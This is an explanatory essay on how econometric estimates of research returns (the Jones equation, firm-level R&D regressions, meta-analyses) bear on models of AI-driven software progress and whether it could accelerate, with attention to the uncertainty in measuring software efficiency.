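# What the econometrics of research and development implies for fitted models of AI research

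## The equation being fitted and the thresholds that matter

A research production function is an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the inputs to research and the level of technology already reached. Economists have spent more than sixty years estimating what research yields, for single firms and for whole countries, and AI forecasters have adopted one of their equations. In the AI version, the inputs are human researchers, computing power for experiments and, increasingly, AI systems. The output is better software for building AI. Because that software can also be used to do research, the equation contains a feedback loop, and a few exponents determine whether progress speeds up or dies away.

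Data on those exponents are scarce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They fitted two versions of their model, and researchers could substitute for scarce computing power in one but not in the other. The forecasts also have a narrow base. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write that their work and an earlier forecast by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson both draw heavily on the estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). What should a forecaster conclude from an elasticity fitted to a few AI labs over about ten years, given how such estimates have fared elsewhere?

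### The Jones equation

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. For a power function, Y = X^a, the elasticity equals the exponent a at every value of X. If a is 1/2, raising X by one percent raises Y by about half a percent, and quadrupling X doubles Y.

The equation that AI forecasters fit descends from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time had "scale effects", meaning that a larger research workforce would make an economy grow faster for good. Jones argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicted this, and modified an earlier model by the economist Paul Romer to fit the record. Erdil and colleagues write the result as

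$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of A. Jones used A for the productivity of a whole economy, but for AI it is software efficiency, the inverse of the training compute required to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold. I is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

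As an example, suppose λ = 1/2 and β = 1/4, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured. A and I both start at 1, and θ is set so that A grows at 40 percent a year. Quadrupling research effort (I) then doubles the growth rate to 80 percent, because 4 to the power 1/2 is 2. The increase is less than fourfold because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, and a λ below 1 represents this loss. As A rises, β makes each further proportional gain harder. By the time A has risen 16-fold, the factor A^(−β) has fallen to 1/2 and growth is back at 40 percent.

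Two doublings of effort therefore produced four doublings of efficiency before the growth rate fell back to its starting value. The ratio of efficiency doublings to effort doublings is the returns to research, r = λ/β, which here equals 2. The equation's exact solution gives the same figure. Under constant effort, A^β rises linearly with time, so a lab with twice the effort ends up with 2^r times the efficiency, in this case four times.

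Some values of the exponents reproduce older theories. Romer's model has β = 0 and λ = 1, so ideas never get harder to find and doubling the workforce permanently doubles the growth rate. If both exponents are zero, progress continues at a fixed rate regardless of spending. Any measure of research effort has to beat this baseline before it belongs in a forecast.

(A note on notation. Multiplying both sides by A gives dA/dt = θA^φ I^λ, with φ = 1 − β, and Whitfill and Wu write it this way. A β of 1/4 is a φ of 3/4. The line between ideas getting harder and getting easier to find, in proportional terms, runs at β = 0, which is φ = 1. A φ between 0 and 1 can mislead a quick reader, because absolute gains in A do get easier there while percentage gains get harder.)

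### When AI does the research

Suppose an AI system can replace a human researcher completely. Whitfill and Wu count the resulting workforce as A times the compute available for running models, divided by the compute that one AI researcher needs. Twice the efficiency means twice as many researchers on the same chips. If research effort consists of nothing else, I is proportional to A, and substituting it into the Jones equation gives

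$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\beta}A^{\lambda} = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

When r is above 1 (λ exceeds β), every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. When r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

With λ = 1/2 and β = 1/4, each doubling of A takes about 84 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into a little over six years. No real software will do that, so Davidson and Houlden model the distance to the effective limits of software as well as the speed-up. If β is 1 instead, r is 1/2 and each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, so progress continues forever but keeps slowing.

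The threshold determines whether growth accelerates or slows, but a forecast also needs to include how quickly it does so, which depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1/2 and r is 1.05, each doubling is less than 2 percent shorter than the one before, which is too gradual to look like an explosion in the data.

The threshold of 1 for r also assumes that research effort rises one-for-one with A. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with a product of three elasticities: the response of research effort to AI capabilities, the response of capabilities to A, and r. Progress accelerates only if the product exceeds 1. So if a one percent gain in efficiency adds only 0.4 percent to research effort, even an r of 2 gives a product of 0.8, and progress slows. Research effort could also rise more than one-for-one with A if better algorithms make each AI researcher smarter as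 well as cheaper to run.

Letting other inputs grow lowers the threshold. Erdil and colleagues model an economy that reinvests part of its output in capital and uses that capital for research. In their model, the condition for explosive growth is r + α > 1, where α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. If α is 0.3, r only has to exceed 0.7. A software-only takeoff holds the stock of hardware fixed, so this lower threshold does not apply to it.

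### Labor and compute as separate inputs

So far research effort has been a single quantity. AI research uses at least two, cognitive labor (human or artificial) and research compute, and a software-only takeoff multiplies the labor while the compute stands still. Everything then turns on how well one replaces the other. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and labor L with the standard constant-elasticity form:

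$$I = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight on compute, 1 − γ is the weight on labor, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Doubling both inputs doubles effort. When σ equals 1, the formula divides by zero, so its limit replaces it: K^γ L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form.

The table gives equal weight to labor and compute, starts both at 1, and then raises labor alone. Its last column keeps λ = 1/2 and β = 1/4, so r is 2 in every row.

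| σ | Effort with 100 times the labor | Effort with 10,000 times the labor | Takeoff condition, compute fixed | Growth of A when r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (or any value below 1) | 1.98 at σ = 1/2 | 2.00 at σ = 1/2 | φ > 1 | slows |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | stays constant |
| 2 (or any value above 1) | 30 at σ = 2 | 2,550 at σ = 2 | φ + λ > 1 | accelerates in the end |

With σ below 1, adding labor can raise effort only up to a ceiling. Growth can then accelerate without limit only if φ > 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as A rises. But if φ were above 1, a fixed team of humans would already be enough for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this "fairly implausible", and Cunningham and colleagues report that the corresponding elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

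At σ = 1 extra labor always helps, but only in proportion to its weight, so λ shrinks to (1 − γ)λ. Above 1, labor eventually supplies nearly all of the effort on its own and compute's weight drops out. The condition φ + λ > 1 is then the old r > 1 in different letters, as long as β is positive. (If β is negative, r is negative too and no longer means anything useful.)

These conditions describe the long run, and the first few years may look very different. At the moment AI takes over the research, whether growth is accelerating depends on whether r times labor's current share of research effort exceeds 1, not on σ. After that, as labor multiplies, its share moves toward zero if σ is below 1 and toward one if σ is above 1. This shift can be slow. Suppose r is 3 and labor starts with a share of one half. If σ is 0.5, acceleration ends once the AI workforce has doubled, but if σ is 0.9, it ends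 only after the workforce has grown 512-fold. Both values fail the long-run condition but imply very different forecasts, so a forecaster needs to know how far σ is from 1 as well as which side it is on.

### What the older studies could measure

Two bodies of economic work might inform these numbers, and they measure different things. One consists of regressions on firms. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, survey this literature and trace its structure to a 1979 survey by the economist Zvi Griliches. The analyst explains a firm's output by its labor, its physical capital and its "knowledge capital", a stock built up from past research spending. Taking logarithms turns the exponents into coefficients that an ordinary linear regression can estimate. Some studies compare levels of output, and others compare growth from one year to the next, which removes any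 permanent difference between firms. The coefficient on knowledge capital is the percentage gain in output from one percent more accumulated research. (Hall and colleagues label it γ, and they also use β, λ and φ, all for quantities other than the ones here.)

That coefficient corresponds most closely to r. If λ is 1, the Jones equation makes A^β grow in step with accumulated effort, so A eventually varies as the research stock to the power 1/β, which is then equal to r. The match is loose because a firm's output is usually its sales or value added, which depend on prices and customers as well as technology, and because knowledge spilling over from other firms enters the regression as a separate term. The regression also can't split the coefficient into λ and β, because simply adding up past spending already assumes a value for λ.

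The other body of work fits the Jones equation, or something close to it, to counts of new patents or to growth in national productivity, meaning the part of output that labor and capital don't explain. The inputs are research spending or the number of researchers, and the existing stock of ideas. These fits provide direct evidence about λ and β, and therefore about r, but they describe an entire economy or patent system, not a lab trying to cut its training costs.

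Neither literature provides much evidence on σ for researchers and compute. The standard firm regression assumes the Cobb-Douglas form, which fixes σ at 1, and its inputs are those used to make goods, not to do research. The national equations usually have only one research input, either people or money, so they have no σ to estimate.

Even a well-measured number from either literature might not apply in other settings. Hall and colleagues caution that the return to research depends on a firm's strategy, its competitors' strategies and an unpredictable economy. They see no reason to expect it to be stable over time or across sectors and countries, and say that measuring it is not a search for a "scientific constant". An AI forecaster who borrows such a figure needs a separate argument that it holds inside an AI lab.

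Each of these fits, old or new, also raises the question of whether the data could determine the parameter at all. Economists call this identification, and it depends only partly on sample size. The Jones equation has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so an analyst needs at least four readings of A even if the equation holds exactly, but even a hundred readings can fail to determine them.

Suppose research effort doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, both at perfectly constant rates. Erdil and colleagues show that two such exponential series determine r, which is 2 here, but not λ and β separately. The pair λ = 1/2 and β = 1/4 and the pair λ = 1/10 and β = 1/20 both fit the data perfectly, and both would still fit after another decade of the same growth. Yet a sudden tenfold increase in effort would roughly triple the growth rate under the first pair and raise it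 by about a quarter under the second. If AI then took over the research and the first doubling of efficiency took a year, all later doublings together would take about five more years under the first pair and about 28 under the second.

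## What decades of regressions on research spending found

Two series that grow at perfectly steady rates can't separate λ from β, but economists who study firms have more variation to work with. Some companies spend far more on research than others of the same size, and they raise and cut their budgets at different times. The firm regression that goes back to Griliches exploits these differences. Written out in logarithms, it is

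$$\ln Y_{it} = f_i + d_t + a\ln C_{it} + b\ln L_{it} + g\ln S_{it} + h\ln X_{it} + u_{it}$$

Here Y is the output of firm i in year t, C is its physical capital, L is its labor and S is its stock of past research. X is the stock of research done elsewhere, which many studies leave out. Permanent differences between firms, such as management quality, are captured by f, while d captures whatever affects every firm in a given year and u is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest is g, the elasticity of output with respect to the firm's own past research.

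Company accounts don't list S, so the analyst has to build it up from annual research spending R:

$$S_t = (1-\delta)S_{t-1} + R_t$$

Past research loses a fraction δ of its value each year as rivals catch up and products go out of date. Hall and colleagues report that most studies set δ at 15 percent, the figure Griliches used in his early work. To get a starting stock, the analyst divides the first year's spending by the sum of δ and the growth rate of spending. With δ at 15 percent and spending growing 5 percent a year, the starting stock is five times the first year's spending.

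No one has measured the depreciation rate, δ, precisely. Hall (2005), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D: The Depreciation Problem*, tried two methods on the same panel of US manufacturers from 1974 to 2003. The production regression implied depreciation near zero, or even appreciation, while a method that uses firms' market value implied 20 to 40 percent a year. However, g barely depends on the choice of δ. If a firm's spending grows steadily, the log of its research stock is the log of its spending plus a constant, which f absorbs.

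The rate of return (extra yearly output per dollar of research capital) is much more sensitive to δ. Suppose a firm spends 5 percent of its output on research, that spending grows 5 percent a year, and g is 0.08. If δ is 15 percent, research capital equals 25 percent of output, so the return is 0.08/0.25, or 32 percent a year before depreciation and 17 percent after it. If δ is 30 percent, the return is 56 percent before depreciation and 26 percent after it.

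### Across firms and within them

The estimates of g in the survey by Hall and colleagues range from 0.01 to 0.25 and center on about 0.08. Estimates that compare firms with each other are generally higher than estimates that follow the same firms over time, and the latter are often not statistically distinguishable from zero. For four of the samples in the survey, a reader can put the two side by side (standard errors in brackets where the survey gives them):

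| Sample | g from pooled comparisons across firms | g from changes within firms |
|---|---|---|
| 390 French firms, 1974–79 | 0.18 (0.02) | 0.022 (0.095) |
| 485 US manufacturers, 1974–93 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 133 US firms, 1966–77 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| About 1,200 US firms, 1964–90 | 0.024 to 0.040 | 0.06 (0.04) |

In the French sample, the estimate falls by a factor of eight, from 0.18 to 0.022, but the within-firm regression is too imprecise to rule out the first figure. The standard error grew almost fivefold, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.16 to 0.21. The drop is therefore weak evidence that most of the apparent effect of research was really the effect of being a good company. In two of the US samples, the estimate rose.

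Comparisons across firms overstate the elasticity because they also pick up anything that tends to accompany research, such as a skilled workforce. In French manufacturing, the cross-firm elasticity fell by half once analysts entered workers with different qualifications separately. Following firms over time removes permanent differences like these, but it also discards most of the information, so errors in the records matter far more and bias the estimate downward. In one US panel, Hall and colleagues note, the variance of research growth within firms was only about 4 percent of the variance in levels.

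As a made-up example, suppose the true log research stock has a variance of 100 across firms, and recording errors add 1. A simple regression in levels recovers 100/101 of the true g. Suppose also that year-to-year changes have a true variance of only 4. The errors from the two years add 2, so a regression on changes recovers 4/6 of the true g, and a true g of 0.18 would produce an estimate of 0.12.

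The published estimates roughly follow this pattern. In *R&D and productivity in OECD firms and industries*, Ugur, Trushin and colleagues (2016) compared the results of different methods, holding other features of the studies fixed. Estimates of g from one-year changes were 0.053 lower than those from pooled comparisons across firms, and estimates from changes over longer periods were 0.021 lower. Measurement error would produce this ordering, because longer gaps average out temporary errors.

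Both biases carry over to AI labs. The lab with the most compute probably also attracts the best researchers, so comparing labs mixes the effect of compute with the effect of talent. Following each lab over time leaves only a few noisy changes to estimate from. A data set of 27 lab-years, like Whitfill and Wu's, is too small to do much about either problem.

### 1,253 estimates

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and treats each estimate as a data point. Earlier reviews of this literature mostly used one estimate per study, or only the statistically significant ones. Ugur and colleagues used all the estimates in 65 studies published between 1980 and 2013, except four outliers. They also tested for selective publication. Small samples produce large standard errors, so an estimate from a small sample must be large to be statistically significant. If insignificant results tend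 to go unpublished, published estimates will rise with their standard errors. The slope of that relationship measures the selection, which by convention is considered substantial if the slope is 1 or more.

| What the studies estimated | Estimates (studies) | Average | Variation beyond sampling error | The same, after allowing for study traits | Selection slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity g, firms | 773 (37) | 0.077 (0.012) | 98% | 97% | 0.48 (0.53) |
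| Elasticity g, industries | 135 (9) | 0.074 (0.021) | 86% | 64% | 0.50 (0.39) |
| Rate of return, firms | 192 (21) | 14.0% (1.7) | 81% | 77% | 1.40 (0.29) |
| Rate of return, industries | 153 (12) | 14.4% (2.7) | 17% | 0% | 0.75 (0.27) |

The average elasticity of 0.077 is close to the center of the older survey. The test finds no significant selection among the elasticity estimates, but this is weak evidence because, as Ugur and colleagues point out, the test has low power. Selection is substantial among firm-level estimates of the rate of return. Their corrected average is 14 percent, below the 15 percent depreciation that most of the same studies assume, which taken literally means that firms have spent decades on research that doesn't pay for itself.

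A fault in the method probably explains much of this. Regressions that directly estimate the rate of return use the ratio of research spending to output and set depreciation to zero, so they count spending that only replaces obsolete knowledge as if it added to the stock. Hall and colleagues calculate that with research growing 3 to 10 percent a year and depreciation at 15 percent, the true gross return is 2.5 to 5 times the estimate. Multiplying by 2.5 raises an estimate of 14 percent to 35 percent. These regressions also usually relate a year's research to the same year's growth, although studies have found delays of under two years to about twenty between research and its payoff.

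The fourth and fifth columns show the share of the variation between estimates that sampling error can't explain. For firm elasticities, that share is nearly all of the variation. For industry rates of return it is 17 percent, but industries may still earn different returns, because the share is also low when each estimate is very imprecise.

Estimates also vary widely within single studies. Ugur and colleagues' model for firm elasticities allows each study its own average and its own degree of selection. If only sampling error remained, estimates from the same study would spread around the fitted line with a standard deviation of about one standard error, but the fitted value is 4.4 standard errors. When one team working on one topic varies the sample, the controls or the method, its estimates differ by much more than the reported standard errors suggest.

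### The exponents of the Jones equation

To estimate λ and β themselves, forecasters have to use studies of national and industrial idea production, which usually report φ = 1 − β instead of β.

Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, pooled estimates of φ and found an average just below one. This means β is slightly above zero, so ideas slowly get harder to find. In the working-paper version, Neves and Sequeira (2017), *The Production of Knowledge*, the confidence interval for the average extends above one, where ideas get easier to find. Neves and Sequeira later did a companion meta-analysis for research inputs, which Erdil and colleagues summarize as showing fairly strong diminishing returns. Its average λ is around 0.2, so doubling research inputs raises the rate of discovery by about 15 percent.

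In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) set φ at 1/2 and the exponent on research labor at 2/5 to illustrate how capital-heavy research would affect growth. They describe these values as consistent with their own survey of existing estimates. Their β is much larger than in the meta-analyses, and the response to inputs is twice as strong.

Besiroglu and colleagues' values put r, which is λ/(1 − φ), at 0.8 for labor alone, below the takeoff threshold of 1. With λ at 0.2, r depends entirely on how far φ is from one:

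| φ | β | r when λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | no finite value |

Here, the difference between a φ of 0.8 and a φ of 0.95 separates steady exponential growth from rapid acceleration, though in most of economics two studies with those estimates would count as in good agreement. An average just below one, with an interval that extends above one, is compatible with the last three rows, so it doesn't determine how strong the feedback would be.

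Combining the two averages is also risky. Steady growth identifies only r, so a study that reports a high φ will tend to report a low λ. Using the φ from one group of studies with the λ from another may give an r that none of them found.

The choice of measure also affects these estimates. Neves and Sequeira find that φ tends to be higher when researchers measure knowledge by patents and lower when they use only rich countries or industrial data. It is also lower with instrumental variables, a technique that relies on changes in inputs with an outside cause. Patents are a flawed measure because a change in patent law can multiply filings without any change in research. Erdil and colleagues warn that if an analyst uses patents to measure the research input, such a change will push the estimate of λ toward zero.

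### Why the estimates disagree

If biased methods caused the disagreement, studies that used the same method on similar data would mostly agree. Ugur and colleagues can test this because they recorded how each study was done. They found that method has a large effect on g, which averages 0.077. Measuring output by value added instead of sales raises g by 0.048, and building the research stock the standard way raises it by 0.050 compared with the alternatives.

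Once the model includes all the significant traits of method and sample, its estimate of the standard deviation of g between studies falls from 0.060 to 0.048. These traits therefore explain a bit more than a third of the variance between studies, and most of it remains. Ugur and colleagues conclude that the traits explain about 1 percent of the heterogeneity, because the unexplained share of variation falls only from 98 to 97 percent. This understates their result, since that share barely moves when sampling error is a tiny part of the total, even if the differences between studies shrink a lot.

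AI data avoid at least one of these problems. A company that uses research to gain market power and raise its prices looks more productive, because analysts adjust its sales only by an industry-wide price index. The training compute needed to reach a fixed score isn't calculated from prices, so it avoids this bias. But a forecaster who fits a model to AI data still has to choose the lags, the controls and the measure of inputs, and those choices changed the older estimates a good deal.

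Some of the spread is real and follows from the definition of an elasticity, because g equals the rate of return multiplied by the ratio of research stock to output. If every firm earned 30 percent on research, a firm whose research stock equals 10 percent of its output would have a g of 0.03, and one at 50 percent would have a g of 0.15. Those values span half of the surveyed range, even though the rate of return is the same. The meta-analysis is consistent with this, finding that research-intensive firms have higher elasticities than other firms but that their rates of return are not detectably different.

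Rates of return also vary a lot, so borrowing one instead of an elasticity may not help. Hall and colleagues cite a study of large firms in which returns ranged from 25 percent in chemicals to 160 percent in transportation equipment. They describe estimates of the return as less stable than estimates of the elasticity.

Real differences are the most awkward explanation for AI, because better econometrics on manufacturing firms would not help. A young AI lab whose accumulated research spending is twice its annual sales would have a g of 0.6 at a 30 percent return, far outside the survey's range. AI research also uses a different mix of inputs from the work behind most of the older exponents, in which people were nearly the whole cost. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated idea production for two computer vision tasks from models published between 2012 and 2021. Their results imply that a competitive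 firm doing research with deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US research in science and engineering.

Selective publication has clearly affected economics in general. Gechert and colleagues reviewed 24 meta-analyses from across the field and found significant publication bias in 17. Also in 17 of the 24, the corrected effect was much closer to zero than the conventional view, or had the opposite sign. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine* (Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) also covers economics, where correcting for the bias cut the median standardized effect from 0.20 to 0.07.

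Selection seems to be milder in the literature on research spending, at least for elasticities. Reviewers add to it when they choose which estimates to use. One earlier review, which relied on significant estimates, put the average elasticity at 0.118, and another, which took the median from each study, got 0.109 before correcting for bias. Using all the estimates lowered the average to 0.077. But this kind of selection mostly shifts the average by removing low and insignificant results, so it's a poor explanation for why the remaining estimates differ so much.

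A forecaster can't run the same test on AI, because there are so few published fits that a slope through them would mean very little. Researchers who fit models of AI research have just as much freedom to choose among specifications, and forecasters often cite a single preferred value. Forecasters can respond by looking at every specification tried in a paper and discounting a striking result that appears in only one.

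### What has held up

Higher research spending is usually associated with higher output. Of the studies that Ugur and colleagues collected, all but one had a positive median estimate, and in 90 percent the typical estimate was significant at the 10 percent level. The average estimates for firms and industries remain positive after correction for selection. This evidence supports the assumption in AI forecasts that more research effort produces more progress, but it does not support any particular value of λ.

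A firm's research also benefits others. Some of the clearest evidence comes from case studies, which add up what different parties gained from particular inventions. Hall and colleagues describe a study of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return to society was about 56 percent a year, compared with 25 percent for the innovating firm. They caution that such studies tend to cover successful inventions and leave out the cost of failed projects.

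The size of spillovers has been harder to measure with regressions. A well-known study of 22 developed countries found that a country's productivity rose with the research of its trading partners, weighted by how much it imported from each. The economist Wolfgang Keller then replaced the import shares with random weights and still found significant spillovers. So the result came from the total amount of foreign research, and the study had not shown that trade carried the knowledge. Another team reran the study with an estimator better suited to small samples and found that the effect of foreign research was no longer significant, while that of domestic research hardly changed.

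Ugur, Churchill and Luong (2020), in *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?*, pooled this literature and found an average spillover that is positive but usually smaller than the effect of a firm's own research. Among studies with enough statistical power, the average spillover was too small to matter in practice. After allowing for differences between studies and for research quality, it was large and significant in the richer OECD countries but insignificant in the full sample. In the 2016 meta-analysis, the average elasticities for firms and industries are almost identical, although an industry's should be higher because it includes what firms learn from each other. Ugur and colleagues suspect that the models or the measures of spillovers are at fault.

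Spillovers matter for AI even without a reliable estimate of their size. Labs read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's models. An analyst who explains one lab's software progress by that lab's effort alone will attribute to that effort some progress that came from work done elsewhere. The error gets worse if effort across the field grows at a different rate from the lab's own.

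### Carrying an estimate to a new setting

The record has not produced a number that a forecaster can carry from one setting to another, and a simple random-effects model shows how much this adds to the uncertainty. Write the estimate from study j as

$$\hat g_j = \mu + v_j + e_j$$

where μ is the average across all settings, v is how far this study's setting and method put it from the average, and e is sampling error. The standard error printed in a paper describes e and contains no information about v.

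For firm elasticities, Ugur and colleagues' results put μ at 0.077 with a standard error of 0.012, and the standard deviation of v at 0.060. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average therefore runs from 0.053 to 0.101, which looks like a precise finding. But someone who wants the elasticity in a new setting needs to include v:

$$\sqrt{0.060^2 + 0.012^2} \approx 0.061$$

The 95 percent range becomes −0.04 to 0.20, about five times as wide. If v is normally distributed, the elasticity in the new setting has about a one in ten chance of being below zero. More studies would reduce the 0.012 but would not change the 0.060.

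Things get worse for a forecaster with only one study. Suppose it reports a standard error of 0.01, as a study of 197 French firms did for its estimate of 0.25. Applying that estimate elsewhere brings in two independent draws of v, one for the place where it came from and one for the place where it's going:

$$\sqrt{0.060^2 + 0.060^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.085$$

The effective standard error is more than eight times the reported one. Anyone who knows the rest of the literature would do better to use the average than the 0.25.

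Part of v comes from differences in method between studies, so 0.060 overstates how much the true elasticity varies. Those differences still matter to a forecaster who borrows an estimate, because that estimate also depends on the method used to produce it. The 0.060 does not apply directly to r or λ, which are different quantities, but it shows how large the missing component can be in a field with hundreds of estimates and sixty years of practice.

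Variation in r between kinds of software can make it much less certain that r exceeds 1. Suppose a fit to one kind of software gives r = 1.2 with a standard error of 0.1. Based on that fit alone, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 98 percent. Now suppose that r also varies between that software and frontier AI with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is proportionally smaller than the spread of firm elasticities around their average. The total standard deviation is then 0.51, and the chance falls to about 65 percent. The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Measuring it would require fits to several kinds of software, each with comparable measures of progress and effort, rather than more years of data on one kind.

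## Measuring software progress and research effort

Comparable measures of progress and effort are hard to get even for one kind of software. The simplest estimate of r needs only two numbers, the growth rate of software efficiency and the growth rate of research effort:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

Each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Software efficiency that triples every year has a g of 1.10, and efficiency that rises tenfold has a g of 2.30. If efficiency triples while research effort doubles (a g of 0.69), r is about 1.6.

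The formula comes from the Jones equation plus an assumption. Taking logarithms of the equation and asking how each side changes over time gives

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_I - \beta g_A$$

If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side is zero and g_A/g_I equals λ/β, which is r. If progress is speeding up, the left side is positive and the ratio is below r. Suppose λ = 1/2 and β = 1/4, so that r is 2, and research effort grows at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year while efficiency triples each year. Progress will keep speeding up until efficiency rises tenfold a year, but an analyst who estimates r from today's ratio gets 0.96, less than half the true value.

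Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, defend the assumption on the grounds that compute has grown fast enough for any such imbalance to halve within months. In the Jones equation, a small imbalance halves in about ln 2/(λg_I) years. With effort growing at 1.15, that is 7 months if λ is 1, but 14 months if λ is 1/2 and three years if λ is 0.2, the average in the economists' meta-analysis. So the approximation is good only if λ is fairly high, and the growth ratio provides no way to check. (Likelihood-based fits can drop the assumption, but they need readings of A at many dates.)

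### Software efficiency as a residual

Nobody observes software efficiency directly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI researchers calculate it the way economists calculate national productivity, as a residual, which here is the gain in capability that extra training compute doesn't explain. A therefore also includes anything else that raises capability and any error in the compute figures.

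Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's calculation is a good example. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. If γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from one percent more training compute with the same software, then

$$g_A = \frac{g_{\text{horizon}}}{\gamma} - g_{\text{compute}}$$

They estimated γ at 0.454 from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but hardly at all in training method. A time horizon that doubles every seven months has a log growth rate of about 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, the log growth rate of compute that would have produced this improvement with unchanged software. If training compute actually grew fourfold a year, a log growth rate of 1.39, software accounts for the remaining 1.23, or 3.4x a year. Their own estimate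 is 3.5x, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9x to 37x.

Subtracting one large number from another magnifies errors. The same calculation gives 4.9x a year with γ at 0.40 and 2.7x with γ at 0.50.

The best-known estimate comes from an older paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, but not post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put many capability tests on one scale and found faster progress, about 6x a year with their main method and 10x when they matched individual models.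 Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess for all of training, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x.

These figures are so uncertain partly because few models have known compute and comparable scores. The matching method pairs an earlier model with a later one that performs as well using less compute, and a single pair can give an absurd answer. Ho mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that rate would be 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

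The measured rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image classification halved. At 60 percent accuracy, it halved every 7.7 months, an efficiency gain of about 3x a year. At 88 percent, close to the best systems of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, or roughly 250,000x a year. The second rate is implausible, but an analyst who looked only at frontier performance would have had no other estimate to report.

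Fitting a statistical model to all the data at once avoids such extremes but requires more assumptions. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given date. If software quality varied between labs and was correlated with dataset size, the regression misjudges the return to data. The method divides the time trend by that return, so underestimating the return overstates software progress. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill compared the regression with experiments that hold algorithms fixed. His first-pass estimate was that the regression overstates progress by a factor of about nine. If that factor applied to the whole 3x estimate, g_A would fall from 1.10 to 0.12, or about 13 percent a year.

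Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, compares three well-known figures of roughly 3x to 4x a year. Two describe the cost of training a model to a given level, and one the cost of running it. Running costs determine how many AI researchers can run on a given set of chips, yet nearly all estimates of r use training efficiency.

### Compute and data inside the residual

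Software efficiency gains of 10x a year are hard to reconcile with how little AI systems have changed in some respects. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later and has a fairly similar design. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho's two explanations are better data and improvements that save more compute at larger scale.

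The evidence on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with modern and older methods and compared the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the individual changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 that comes from multiplying the separate gains.

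The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that underlies today's language models. The avoidable part of the prediction error is proportional to compute to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. For the same error, the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute therefore grows as LSTM compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. This ratio nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in LSTM compute.

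An invention from 2017 keeps adding to measured software progress as long as labs keep increasing training compute, even if researchers discover nothing new. In the growth ratio, all of that progress counts as a result of research effort, even though it would stop if training compute stopped growing.

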